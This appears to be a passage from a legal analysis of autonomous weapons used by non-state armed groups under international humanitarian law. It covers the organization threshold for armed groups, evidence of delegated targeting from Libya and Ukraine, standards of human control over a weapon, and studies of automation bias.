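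A group that buys drones with closed software may be unable to tell whether the software works, and a faulty update could suddenly make a compliant force dangerous. The capacity to comply still belongs to the group if someone tests the drones, keeps them within the conditions in which they work, and withdraws them when they fail. Armies have always relied on fuses and guidance systems that few soldiers understand. If nobody makes these checks, the group can't take credit for how the drones perform, because good performance is a matter of luck.

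Armed groups may not obtain such weapons soon. Radin and Coats expected them to use cheap, replaceable drones that they could print or assemble from commercial parts. The ICRC warned in March 2026 that other users were loosening the constraints on where autonomous weapons operate and what they strike, and that swarms and the use of AI in targeting added to the risk of losing human control.

### Armed groups that exist only online

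Lawyers have already debated whether groups of hackers who know one another only online can be parties to a conflict if nobody can make them follow the law.

Geiss argued that such a group could not qualify. Its leaders can issue orders over the internet, but they have few means of enforcing them on people scattered around the world, and it is often impossible to tell in time who is behind a given computer. Other experts at the time disagreed about whether the difficulty of enforcement should exclude these groups. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, is a little more open to them. A group organized only online would need an internal structure that shows it can implement basic rules of IHL, which is a high threshold, but it is not disqualified just because its members never meet.

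A report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy (2025) says, in discussing hackers who fight for a State, that a disciplinary system needs clear rules of conduct and sanctions to enforce them. An online group can criticize or exclude a member, but the report notes doubts about whether such social sanctions are enough. For conflicts that involve armed groups, it says that a group organized mainly or exclusively online is unlikely to meet the organization criterion.

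Most groups that launch drones would easily pass this test, because their leaders can confiscate a crew's drones, demote its commander or lock up anyone who disobeys. The debate about hackers therefore supports the claim that a party must be able to enforce rules on its members, but it offers little support for the claim that a party must also be able to control its weapons after release.

Malware that spreads by itself is a closer counterpart to an uncontrolled drone. The ICRC's rules for civilian hackers, which Rodenhäuser reproduces, ban tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately. That rule concerns whether releasing the malware is lawful, and it does not make the release evidence that the hackers are disorganized. By analogy, a crew that launches drones it cannot control may be breaking the law while belonging to a well-organized group.

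The disagreement over whether the capacity to comply is a requirement has carried over into this debate. CCDCOE's *Non-international armed conflict*, an entry in a NATO-linked research centre's online guide to cyber law, lists the capability to comply with IHL as one indicator of organization. None of the passages it quotes from the official positions of the African Union and seven States makes that capability a condition.

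Geiss suggested that the disagreement exists because lawyers have never settled which purpose the organization criterion serves. To Geiss, a 2008 report by a committee of the International Law Association seemed to put the ability to sustain heavy fighting ahead of compliance, since it suggested that a group might need less organization where the violence was more intense. On that view, autonomous weapons would strengthen a group's claim to be a party to the conflict.

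The law is unlikely to relax its standard for new kinds of group. *Virtual Groups and the Triggering of Armed Conflicts*, an article in a Nordic journal, examines the legal basis of the organization requirement in three provisions and concludes that none can currently be reinterpreted to suit online groups. If that is right, a group that relies on autonomous weapons must also meet the ordinary standard, whatever that standard turns out to be.

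### What follows if the group is not a party

If an assessor accepts the whole argument and finds that a group cannot comply, the consequences depend on which threshold the group has failed to meet and on who else is fighting.

The consequences are mildest under Additional Protocol II. The Protocol does not cover a group that cannot "implement" it, but common Article 3 and customary law still apply if the group meets their lower threshold. An assessor can therefore refuse to apply the Protocol because of a group's uncontrolled drones and still treat the group as a party to an armed conflict.

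If the group also fails to meet the lower threshold, much depends on whether another armed conflict is under way, such as one between the same government and a different rebel force.

| | The group is a party | The group is not a party, but another armed conflict is under way | The group is not a party, and there is no armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the group's attacks | IHL and domestic law | Domestic law, and IHL for acts linked to the other conflict | Domestic law |
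| War crimes charges | Possible against both sides | Possible for acts linked to the other conflict | Not possible |
| Government's use of lethal force | It may target the group's fighters because of their role | It may target individuals while they take a direct part in the other conflict | Policing rules under human rights law |

Rodenhäuser explains that war crimes charges can be brought even when a group is not a party to the conflict, because the rules of IHL whose violation is a crime bind private individuals if their acts are linked to an armed conflict. American judges convicted German industrialists on this basis after the Second World War. International tribunals have since found a link where the conflict played a substantial part in a person's ability to commit the act, their decision to commit it, how they did it, or its purpose. A crew that launched drones at an army convoy to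 help another rebel force would probably satisfy this test, even if its group were too disorganized to be a party.

Where there is no other armed conflict, prosecutors can still charge the crew with murder or terrorism under domestic law. They could also do so during a non-international armed conflict, because fighters in such a conflict have no immunity for lawful acts of war. A finding that the group lacked the ability to comply therefore makes little difference to the crew in a domestic court.

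It makes a large difference in an international court. Crimes against humanity do not require an armed conflict, but under the Rome Statute they require an attack directed against a civilian population and a State or organizational policy behind it. If drones strike civilians' trucks because the trucks have the same outline as army trucks, the strikes are poor evidence of an attack directed against civilians. A court that has just found the group disorganized may also hesitate to find an organizational policy.

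Human rights law would still bind the government, and would limit killing and detention more strictly than IHL does. Whether it also binds armed groups is disputed. The civilians on the road could therefore gain protection against the army but lose the international rules that most clearly forbid the group's attacks.

### Losing obligations by losing control

Perversely, a group that gives up control over its weapons completely may therefore escape IHL, which binds a group that keeps control. Radin and Coats do not discuss this problem.

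The rules on who may be attacked could discourage people from keeping control of their weapons. According to the Geneva Academy, many would say that a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities through a cyber operation with a delayed effect loses protection from attack only while controlling its deployment or effects. If the same approach applied to drones, someone outside any organized group who launched a drone that nobody could recall would regain protection almost at once, while the drone was still searching for a target. A more careful person who kept control of the drone would remain a lawful target for longer.

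Part of the perverse result is unavoidable. IHL places its collective duties on parties to a conflict, and any threshold for becoming a party will leave some dangerous people, such as a mob, free of those duties.

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Non-state armed groups* says that the criteria in Additional Protocol II also serve as a reminder that an armed group which conducts military operations has "obligations of organization", including respect for IHL in combat. A group that let its control over weapons lapse would then be violating a duty, and could not rely on that violation to escape the law. But these obligations bind only a group that is already a party to the conflict. They would cover a force that was organized when it began to delegate targeting, but not, for example, five people who bought three hundred drones last month.

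A group cannot escape its obligations under humanitarian law just by announcing that its weapons are out of control. According to the ICRC, the existence of an armed conflict depends on the facts, whether or not the parties declare or recognize it. This principle also limits governments, many of which have been reluctant to admit that they are fighting an armed conflict and might welcome a technical reason to call their enemies criminals. An assessor should look for evidence of incapacity that is independent of both sides, such as recovered drones, their software and the testimony of crews.

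### When a group loses control during a war

Most groups that adopt autonomous weapons will already be fighting, so an assessor will more often have to decide whether a group is still a party to the conflict than whether a new group has become one.

Milanovic, in *End of application of international humanitarian law*, starts from the principle that IHL stops applying once the conditions that triggered it are no longer met. For IHL to keep applying to a non-international armed conflict, the conflict must meet the threshold at every moment. If that threshold includes the capacity to comply, IHL stops applying to the conflict when a group loses that capacity.

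Milanovic allows exceptions where there is a good reason of text, principle or policy. Avoiding the perverse result is a strong candidate for such a reason, and so is the need for stable rules. A group's control over its drones may vary from month to month as it gains or loses technicians, radio equipment and suppliers. If IHL applied only while the group had that control, soldiers would not know whether they could lawfully shoot at a fighter, and the wounded and detained would lose protections whenever the group lost control.

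The ICRC sets a much higher bar for the end of a conflict. A conflict can end when a party ceases to exist, for example because its enemy has completely defeated it or it has demobilized. Armed Groups and International Law's *When NIACs end* (2026), a blog post on the end of non-international armed conflicts, applies this criterion to the AAKG, a militia in the Central African Republic. About 500 AAKG fighters joined the national army during 2024, and the group's fighting with a rebel group called the UPC had paused since that July. The post still concludes that the AAKG had not ceased to exist, because a group may continue to exist after most of it has demobilized if remnants stay active.

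By that measure, a force that still has its fighters, commanders and workshops does not cease to exist just because it loses control of its drones, and it is probably fighting harder than before. Under the ICRC's approach, IHL would still bind the force, and its crews and commanders could still face war crimes charges. Even if an assessor preferred Milanovic's general principle and found no exception, the end of the conflict would not excuse crimes committed during it.

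Under the higher bar, two groups with the same weapons, the same number of members and the same lack of control could have different legal status, because one was organized before it bought its drones and the other was never organized. That is untidy, but it means Radin and Coats's argument would mainly affect new groups that build themselves around AWS from the start.

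## Finding out which targeting functions a group has handed over

An assessor has to establish what a group's weapons do without a person before deciding that the group has built itself around autonomous weapons. Many drones can fly either under a pilot's control or on their own, and people on the ground cannot tell the difference. A manual or a recovered computer may show what a weapon could do, but the assessor usually needs logs, intercepted orders or accounts from the people who launched it to establish what it did on a particular day.

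### The four functions in turn

Acquiring a target starts with human choices about where the weapon searches, for how long and for what kind of object. The crew of the drones over the road chose the road, the hour and the outline of a truck. The only step left to the drone was identifying a shape in its camera image as a truck, and no person took part in that step. The best evidence that a group has handed over this step is the target profile stored on board and the mission file that sets the search area. A camera in the wreckage is weak evidence, because piloted drones carry cameras too. A computer that can process images is stronger evidence, though it may only have helped the drone to navigate.

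Of the targeting functions a group can hand over, tracking matters least by itself, because a person may still have chosen the target. Ordinary camera drones can follow a car that their owner has tapped on a screen, and a weapon's crew may have picked out a truck in the same way. Video seldom shows whether a person or the software selected the truck, since the box around it looks the same in either case. An unaltered log of the operator's commands can show which it was.

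Most disputes are about whether the crew or the drone selected the target. The crew may have chosen a particular truck, or they may have decided only to attack army trucks and left the drone to find one. An assessor can ask the crew whether anyone knew at launch which truck the drone would hit, and check the answer against the timing. If the trucks reached the road after the launch, probably nobody had chosen one beforehand, and anyone choosing one later would have needed a working link to the drone.

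A person keeps control of the attack if the weapon waits for a command to strike, and some control if they can call off its final dive. Whether the weapon had a working link to an operator at that stage is therefore important evidence. A drone without an antenna probably had no operator after launch, unless it trailed a fibre-optic cable, as many piloted drones in Ukraine do. But a missing link does not prove that the drone selected its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no link either.

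Witnesses may have reasons to misdescribe which functions the group handed over. A crew accused of killing civilians may say the weapon selected the target, and a commander who wants the group to look disciplined may insist that a person approved every strike. Testimony therefore deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's own interest.

### What it means to select a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) breaks target selection into the steps NATO forces use. Staff officers narrow a pool of candidates by deciding which kinds of target matter, finding and describing particular ones, checking the intelligence, confirming that each is lawful to attack, and ranking them. Just before the strike, the crew confirms that the object it has found is the one on the list.

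Armed forces already use software at every stage of this process, but Sari finds that no existing system automates all of it. A deployed weapon that did so would need computing power and intelligence feeds close to those of a headquarters. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select its target. Autonomous weapons lie in between. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon for attacking air-defence radars, searches an area set by its crew and compares the signals it detects with a stored library. People chose the category of target, but when the Harpy finds a match, it dives on it without further human approval.

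Sari concludes that even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, selection is never fully automated. The useful question is which tasks people did before activation and which they left to the machine. This question suits an inquiry into an armed group, which may keep no target lists. In the group with drones over the road, people decided that army trucks were worth hitting, supplied the outline and picked the road, but nobody checked that any particular truck belonged to the army.

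"Identify" causes similar trouble. Sari finds at least five meanings of the word in the debates of the UN expert group on these weapons:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the individual target a person chose
- matching it to a stored profile
- drawing up that profile before launch
- judging that the object is lawful to attack

When a captured crew member says that a drone "identified" a truck, the assessor has to ask what the drone did. It may have confirmed a truck that the crew had already chosen, in which case a person selected the target, or it may have matched a passing truck to an outline and so made the final selection itself.

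Governments disagree about whether matching amounts to selecting. In 2018 Britain argued that Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, could detect targets within limits its controller set but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. On that view, the drones over the road would not select either, because people supplied the outline. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), rejects this view. Both the draft and the text that the group adopted in September 2026 cover systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by themselves, but the draft adds that it still covers a system if an operator sets the parameters of the target, or if people use the system only to destroy objects.

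A June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, narrowed the description to exclude a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

A system must perform all three tasks to meet the description, so a single human approval might be enough to exclude it. Some delegations objected that even a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals would have that effect. Sari accepts the concern and would address it by reading "select" broadly enough to include identification, then looking at who actually does what. An assessor can examine the approvals. If a crew member approved ninety strikes in one night, spent two seconds on each and refused none, that person probably didn't select any of the targets.

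Which targeting functions a group has handed over also matters for criminal charges. In its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, the International Criminal Court took directing an attack to mean "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

### Borderline systems

The ICRC counts mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area before diving on a target) and automatic guns like Phalanx as autonomous weapons. In its March 2026 paper, it does not count weapons that only lock on to a target somebody has already defined, and it leaves aside software that helps people decide. Sari's analysis leads to the same classification, except for mines.

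| System | What people decide | What the machine decides | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Which object to hit, and when | At most, how to fly there | No |
| Guidance that locks on to a chosen target | Which object to hit | How to follow and hit it | No |
| Software that recommends targets | Whether to act on the recommendation | Which objects to propose | No, because it applies no force |
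| Loitering munition that searches by itself | The area, the period and the kind of target | Which object to hit, and exactly when | Yes |
| Mine | Where to put it and what sets it off | Nothing beyond reacting to the trigger | Yes for the ICRC, no for Sari |

How a crew uses a weapon can change which row it belongs in. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, and the crew normally fires them expecting them to find one particular target. Sari notes that if the crew widens the settings so that the missile can attack any target of a certain class within a search area, the missile begins to work like an autonomous weapon. The assessor therefore cannot classify the missile by its model name alone and needs the settings used for that launch.

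The term "loitering munition" is an equally poor guide to which functions a group has handed over, because it describes how a weapon flies. Some of these weapons transmit video to a pilot who chooses the target, while others, such as the Harpy, search for targets on their own.

Software that recommends targets can be very influential without being a weapon. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, for example to check whether a flagged phone is at a certain address, and then alerts an analyst. A person still makes at least one decision before such a recommendation leads to the use of force. If an armed group sent the recommendations straight to drones that struck without further human review, the software and drones together would work as an autonomous weapon.

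Sari excludes mines from autonomous weapons because they react to whoever sets them off and do not select among possible targets. Many delegations in the expert group also leave them out, since another treaty text already regulates them. The label matters little to an assessor interested in control, because nobody decides who steps on a mine after it is laid. But it greatly changes the historical record, since armed groups have used autonomous weapons for decades if mines count.

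### What the UN panel established in Libya

Accounts of autonomous attack often start with Libya. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) introduced a report that covers an offensive launched in late March 2020. During that offensive, forces of the Government of National Accord, the UN-backed government in Tripoli, drove back forces affiliated with Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Rešlová reprints the relevant passages in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook.

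According to the panel, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" and other loitering munitions hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target, as an example of the autonomous systems, and wrote that users had set these systems to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually.

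The panel reported that the government side used weapons of this kind in the pursuit and had programmed them to attack without a link. It did not establish that any of them attacked while disconnected, or that an autonomous attack killed anyone. The panel's use of "or" leaves unclear which weapons struck which targets. The panel also wrote of "significant casualties", and an article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, applied those words to Haftar's troops. In context, they seem to describe Haftar's air-defence missile systems.

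Specialists who read the report in 2021 disagreed about how much it implied. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that people did not necessarily know whether it had been. He added that the offensive also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) refers only to a "possible use".

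Sari is sceptical for a different reason. Even taken at face value, the panel's account does not show that the drones developed targets, checked intelligence or formally validated the legality of an attack on board, so it cannot support a claim of complete autonomy. But the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. A Kargu-2 that matched a vehicle to a profile and dived on it without an operator's approval would meet that definition.

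Libya is also a poor example of an armed group using autonomous weapons, because the forces with the Kargu-2 were fighting for the recognized government, with Turkish military support. An assessor can cite the case to show how hard it is to prove autonomy. Logs from a recovered drone or testimony from its crew would have been much better evidence than the panel's general description.

### Better evidence from Ukraine

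A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The New York Times, explains that the Russians had sent the drone to strike a petrol station. It missed the station's propane tanks, hit a wall and exploded. Ukrainian forensic teams examined the wreck and found a small commercial computer but no antenna and no link to an operator. According to Staples, the onboard software chose to attack the tanks, a kind of object it had been trained to recognize. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that several experts considered the system experimental.

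This is much stronger than the evidence from Libya, because it comes from the weapon itself. The hardware is evidence that the drone could process images and that nobody was steering it. It does not by itself show how tightly the crew had limited the search. If the crew meant the drone to hit those particular tanks, people had arguably determined the "specific target or group of targets", and the June 2026 draft would not count the drone as autonomous even though no one was guiding it. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found, it selected the target. The mission file or the software could show which is true.

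An earlier Ukrainian case depends more on testimony. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" within the chosen area. On this account, people chose the area and the drones chose what to hit inside it. But a drone maker has a commercial interest in such a story, and a court would want flight logs or video to support it.

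Both cases show what an investigator can learn from a drone's wreckage and from a witness, but they are not evidence of what armed groups are doing, because state forces used the drones.

### What the record shows about armed groups

Mines and bombs that victims set off are the oldest way for armed groups to delegate targeting, and the easiest to prove. A recovered pressure plate is enough to show that nobody chose the victim.

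A case in Yemen provides evidence that more sophisticated weapons were being developed, but not that they were used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude, the company's AI model, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A weapons engineering cell in northern Yemen used Claude to support three weapons programmes, according to *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*, an analysis by AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. The Houthis, an armed group that has held the capital since 2014, control the area, but Anthropic did not attribute the work directly to them.

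The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cell used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance and control code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic's observations of how the cell used Claude are good evidence of what it was trying to build, but they do not show that it fielded a working weapon or that any weapon selected a target. Even a successful test would not have shown an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because guidance alone takes a rocket to a place that people have chosen.

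The same disclosure described freelancers in Russia working on an autonomous swarm of attack drones. Their project was closer to an autonomous weapon, but it is not evidence that an armed group had one.

The date matters when reading older statements about what groups can obtain. Radin and Coats's 2016 argument partly concerned weapons that had not yet reached the battlefield. In 2022, *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* relied on research concluding that groups were extremely unlikely to obtain sophisticated major weapons without State backing, and it classed autonomous weapons among them. It left out simple handmade devices, partly because they were practically impossible to trace.

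That exclusion covers more today. Staples puts the price of the kind of computer found in Zaporizhzhia at a few hundred dollars. Its maker does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). AI models have also become better at weapons software. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said they would not have been as good a year earlier at optimizing a drone or the software on a missile (Internazionale, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

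An assessor can no longer dismiss an allegation that an armed group used an autonomous weapon just because the group is poor or has no State sponsor. The allegation still needs proof, since a group that could obtain such a weapon may never have used one.

### Two common errors

Some writers treat armed drones as autonomous by default. *A Match Made in Hell*, Yoon's blog post on armed groups, gives Houthi drone attacks on oil infrastructure, airports and a convoy of government officials as examples of autonomous weapons use. It also cites drones that ISIS and Jabhat al-Nusra used in Syria. The post offers no evidence that any of these drones selected its own target. A crew can send a drone to an airport's coordinates, and a pilot with a video link can follow a convoy. An assessor who assumes that such drones are autonomous may conclude that a group has given up control when its pilots choose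 every target, and the pilots will be able to blame a machine for their own decisions.

The other error is to infer autonomy from a manufacturer's advertising. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement shows how a crew outside Tripoli set the drone in March 2020, and STM had an interest in impressing buyers and, after the report, in avoiding blame.

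## Judging control over a single deployment

A drone that selects its own target can still be under human control in the sense the law requires if the people who launched it limited what it could hit, where and for how long. An assessor therefore has to reconstruct what the crew knew and decided before activating the drone, and what the crew could still do once it was in the air. The conclusion can differ between launches of the same drone by the same crew, because the location, time and settings change.

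### Control over effects

At the UN expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the ICRC told delegates that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, according to the UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this view, a crew could release a drone with no radio link and keep control of it, provided the crew had confined it to a place and time in which anything it struck would be lawful to strike.

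Some governments feared that the group's text would require more. Singapore objected to a proposal that users should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. Its delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a person has only seconds to react. Israel objected similarly to the phrase "human judgment and control", and held that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

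The ICRC and these governments are closer than their dispute over wording suggests, since none of them thinks a person must steer every weapon at every moment. They disagree more about the limits that replace constant control. The ICRC regards limits on area and duration, a means of deactivation and similar measures as compulsory for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. Canada did not consider such measures to be existing or cumulative obligations. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that States should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

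Even on Türkiye's reading, existing law can require supervision in a particular attack, because attackers must take every feasible precaution. Suppose the crew of the drones over the road expects that civilians may appear and has a working radio link and an observer on a nearby hill. If it launches without using either, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the law does not require constant control of all weapons.

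### The ICRC's standard

The ICRC derives its standard for autonomous weapons from the rule that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. Nobody intervenes after activation, so people must make that judgement beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike on something the weapon has selected as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. It finds support in the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that normally apply during an attack apply when someone lays the mine.

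This is why the ICRC expects users to assess, at activation, every strike that any person or object might trigger, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. It accepts that nobody can do this for a weapon with an unlimited range of possible targets and situations, so it concludes that users must restrict the target types, the area and the time enough for a person to assess every possible outcome.

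The crew operating the drones over the road would have to consider everyone who might drive a truck with that outline there during the flight. Soldiers are an easy case, but a farmer with the same make of truck or a family that bought one from the army is not. If the crew cannot rule out such civilians, it has to change the plan. It could wait for an hour when only the army can use the road, or pilot the drones and pick each truck itself.

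The "reasonably foreseeable" standard does not require perfect prediction. If the crew's own group planned to shell the neighbouring town that morning, the crew could reasonably have foreseen that civilians would flee along the road. If a dam upstream burst without warning and sent them there, the crew would have a good defence for having launched, but it would still have to stop the drones if it could.

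Sari thinks the standard places too much weight on the moment of activation. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing the information's reliability, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the target about to be struck is the one that was classified. If the weapon selects the target, only the weapon can do the last task, and it does so after launch.

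Sari also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. The ICRC insists that attackers keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, so far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation and the weapon has no operator, only the machine can gather that information from then on. A rule that people must make every legal determination before activation would, taken literally, make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

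The ICRC's best answer is that tight enough limits make the last task almost redundant. If warships are the only things in an area that can match the target profile, it makes little legal difference which one the weapon selects. Sari's objection has more force where military and civilian objects are mixed. There, Sari would let a machine do part of the verification if its user can predict how well it will perform and account for the result afterwards, whereas the ICRC would not allow the weapon to be used. Drones that identify targets only by the outline of a truck are unacceptable on both views, so an assessor will need to choose between the two views only if a group has much better software.

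### Before activation

An assessor can test the crew's preparation with a few factual questions. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, contains practice cases set in realistic operations. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the cases include non-international conflicts and come with questions about IHL.

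The crew's knowledge of the weapon comes first, because limits on area and time mean little if nobody knows how the weapon behaves within them. According to the ICRC, the target profile may cover things that are not military objectives, the sensor may miss the features it needs, the software may match wrongly, or the strike may land in the wrong place. Enemy jamming, deception and hacking make the weapon less reliable in war than in a test. An armed group will rarely have a test range, but it can fly an unarmed drone along a road and count what the software would have struck. Recordings of such flights would be good evidence of control, as would a crew member who could explain when the software makes mistakes.

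Even a careful crew may be unable to predict what a weapon will strike if its design allows machine learning to change how it functions after launch. The ICRC considers that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and it has the same concern about complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many drones. This is more serious than finding that one attack was indiscriminate, because it means nobody can use the weapon lawfully in the normal circumstances of its use. An otherwise lawful weapon can still be used in an indiscriminate attack if it is deployed in the wrong place.

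The assessor should next check the target profile. Operators rely on it to understand what the system can do, according to *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons law. The assessor should ask who wrote the profile, what it would match besides the intended target, and what confidence threshold the software must reach before the weapon strikes. A higher threshold normally spares more civilian objects but misses more military ones, so the crew's choice of threshold is evidence of its priorities.

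A profile is safest if the things it matches do not change their legal status. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", meaning they keep that status however they are used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that the status of a truck or a bus depends on its use, which may change between activation and the strike. An outline or heat signature does not reveal that change. The ICRC thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile the rule of distinction with autonomous attacks on people, whose status may depend on a wound, a gesture of surrender or what they are doing at that moment.

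Limits on area, duration and the number of strikes all reduce how many situations the weapon can meet. The crew with twelve single-use drones can make at most twelve strikes, and a timer can limit the flight to ten minutes. Whether such limits are adequate depends on where the weapon is used. Ten minutes over a market is too long, but a mine-like weapon that waits for a month on a closed military airfield might hit no civilians. The law sets no maximum, and the ICRC told the expert group that the measures it supports do not set one either. The assessor has to ask whether the crew chose its limits to suit the place or left the drone to search until its battery ran out.

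An assessor should also check how old the crew's information about civilians is. A scout's report from the previous evening is little help in judging who will be on a road that farmers use at dawn. According to the ICRC, states sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area. An armed group can seldom fence off a road, but it can post a lookout, choose a stretch beyond the last village, or launch only after its own checkpoint has stopped civilian traffic. Warnings also help if people receive them in time and have another way to travel, but they do not make civilians who stay on the road lawful targets.

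### After activation

Some control may remain after launch, and an assessor can measure it by timing how long a warning takes to change what the drones do. Suppose the lookout on the hill sees a family's truck turn onto the road. The lookout has to recognize the danger and alert the crew, the crew has to decide, and the drones have to receive the command and carry it out. If this takes ninety seconds and a drone dives twenty seconds after it finds a match, the crew could not have saved the truck. The crew might have saved a second truck that arrived five minutes later, and failing to try would count against them.

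Monitoring requires someone who can see the area, through the drone's camera or from the ground, and has time to look. One person watching twelve video feeds is not usefully monitoring twelve drones. The logs may show whether the feeds were open, and the roster may show how many people were on duty.

A radio link is useful only if it works in the conditions the crew expected, so the drone's behavior when it loses the link may matter more than whether it has one. Depending on its settings, the drone might continue the search, fly home, land or destroy itself.

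A group's ability to suspend an attack also depends on who has the authority to do so. If only a regional commander can call off the drones and that commander is asleep, the group has the technical means to stop the attack but no practical control over it. An assessor should look for a standing order that lets the crew, or even the lookout, stop a flight without asking permission.

A timer, a boundary stored on board or a fuse that makes the warhead inert works without a communications link. But these devices act only at a set time or place, so they cannot respond to a truck that arrives in the third minute of a ten-minute flight. They also have to be reliable, so the assessor should ask whether anyone tested them.

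Sari sets out three ways to deal with duties that arise only after activation. The weapon can return control to an operator and supply the information needed for a decision. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or the designers can program it to break off whenever a strike would require an assessment it cannot make. Breaking off is the least technically demanding option, but the attacker loses many targets because the weapon has to turn away even if only civilian property is at risk. The Harpy does this in a narrow way, aborting its attack if the radar it is homing in on stops transmitting. For an armed group with cheap drones, breaking off when in doubt would usually be the most realistic choice, but the drone must be able to detect the reasons for doubt, and software that detects only the outline of a truck will miss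 children in the back.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A supervisor who is able to stop a strike may still approve the wrong one. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians in briefly shown images, then decide whether to kill. A robot then gave random advice, and the participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. About 70% of their initial judgements were correct, but only about half were correct after the robot's advice.

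In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context, in which they could receive advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A group that gives its crews only a brief introduction to a new drone could therefore leave its supervisors trusting the drone more than they should.

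Rare mistakes are harder to notice than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find objects in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor faces much the same problem when a drone that has correctly identified forty army trucks then mistakes a family's truck for another.

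None of these participants was a trained crew member supervising a weapon in combat, so the experiments don't show how often such a person would stop a mistaken strike. Trained crews might do better, though fear, fatigue and having to watch several drones at once might make them do worse. The results are still a reason to doubt a commander's claim that the presence of a supervisor is enough to prove control.

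### A hypothetical error rate

The effect of duration is easier to see with numbers. The following are hypothetical and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose a weapon encounters an average of four protected objects an hour that resemble its target, and misidentifies and strikes 2% of them. If *r* is the number of encounters an hour, *p* the misidentification rate and *T* the time in hours, the expected number of mistaken strikes is *rpT*. The chance of at least one is:

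1 − exp(−*rpT*)

Here exp(−*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*x*. For one hour, *rpT* is 4 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.08, which gives a chance of about 8%. For twelve hours, *rpT* is 0.96 and the chance rises to 62%. If a supervisor stops half of the errors, *p* falls to 1% and the twelve-hour chance falls to 38%.

| Time active | Chance of at least one mistaken strike, no supervisor | With a supervisor who stops half the errors |
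|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 27% | 15% |
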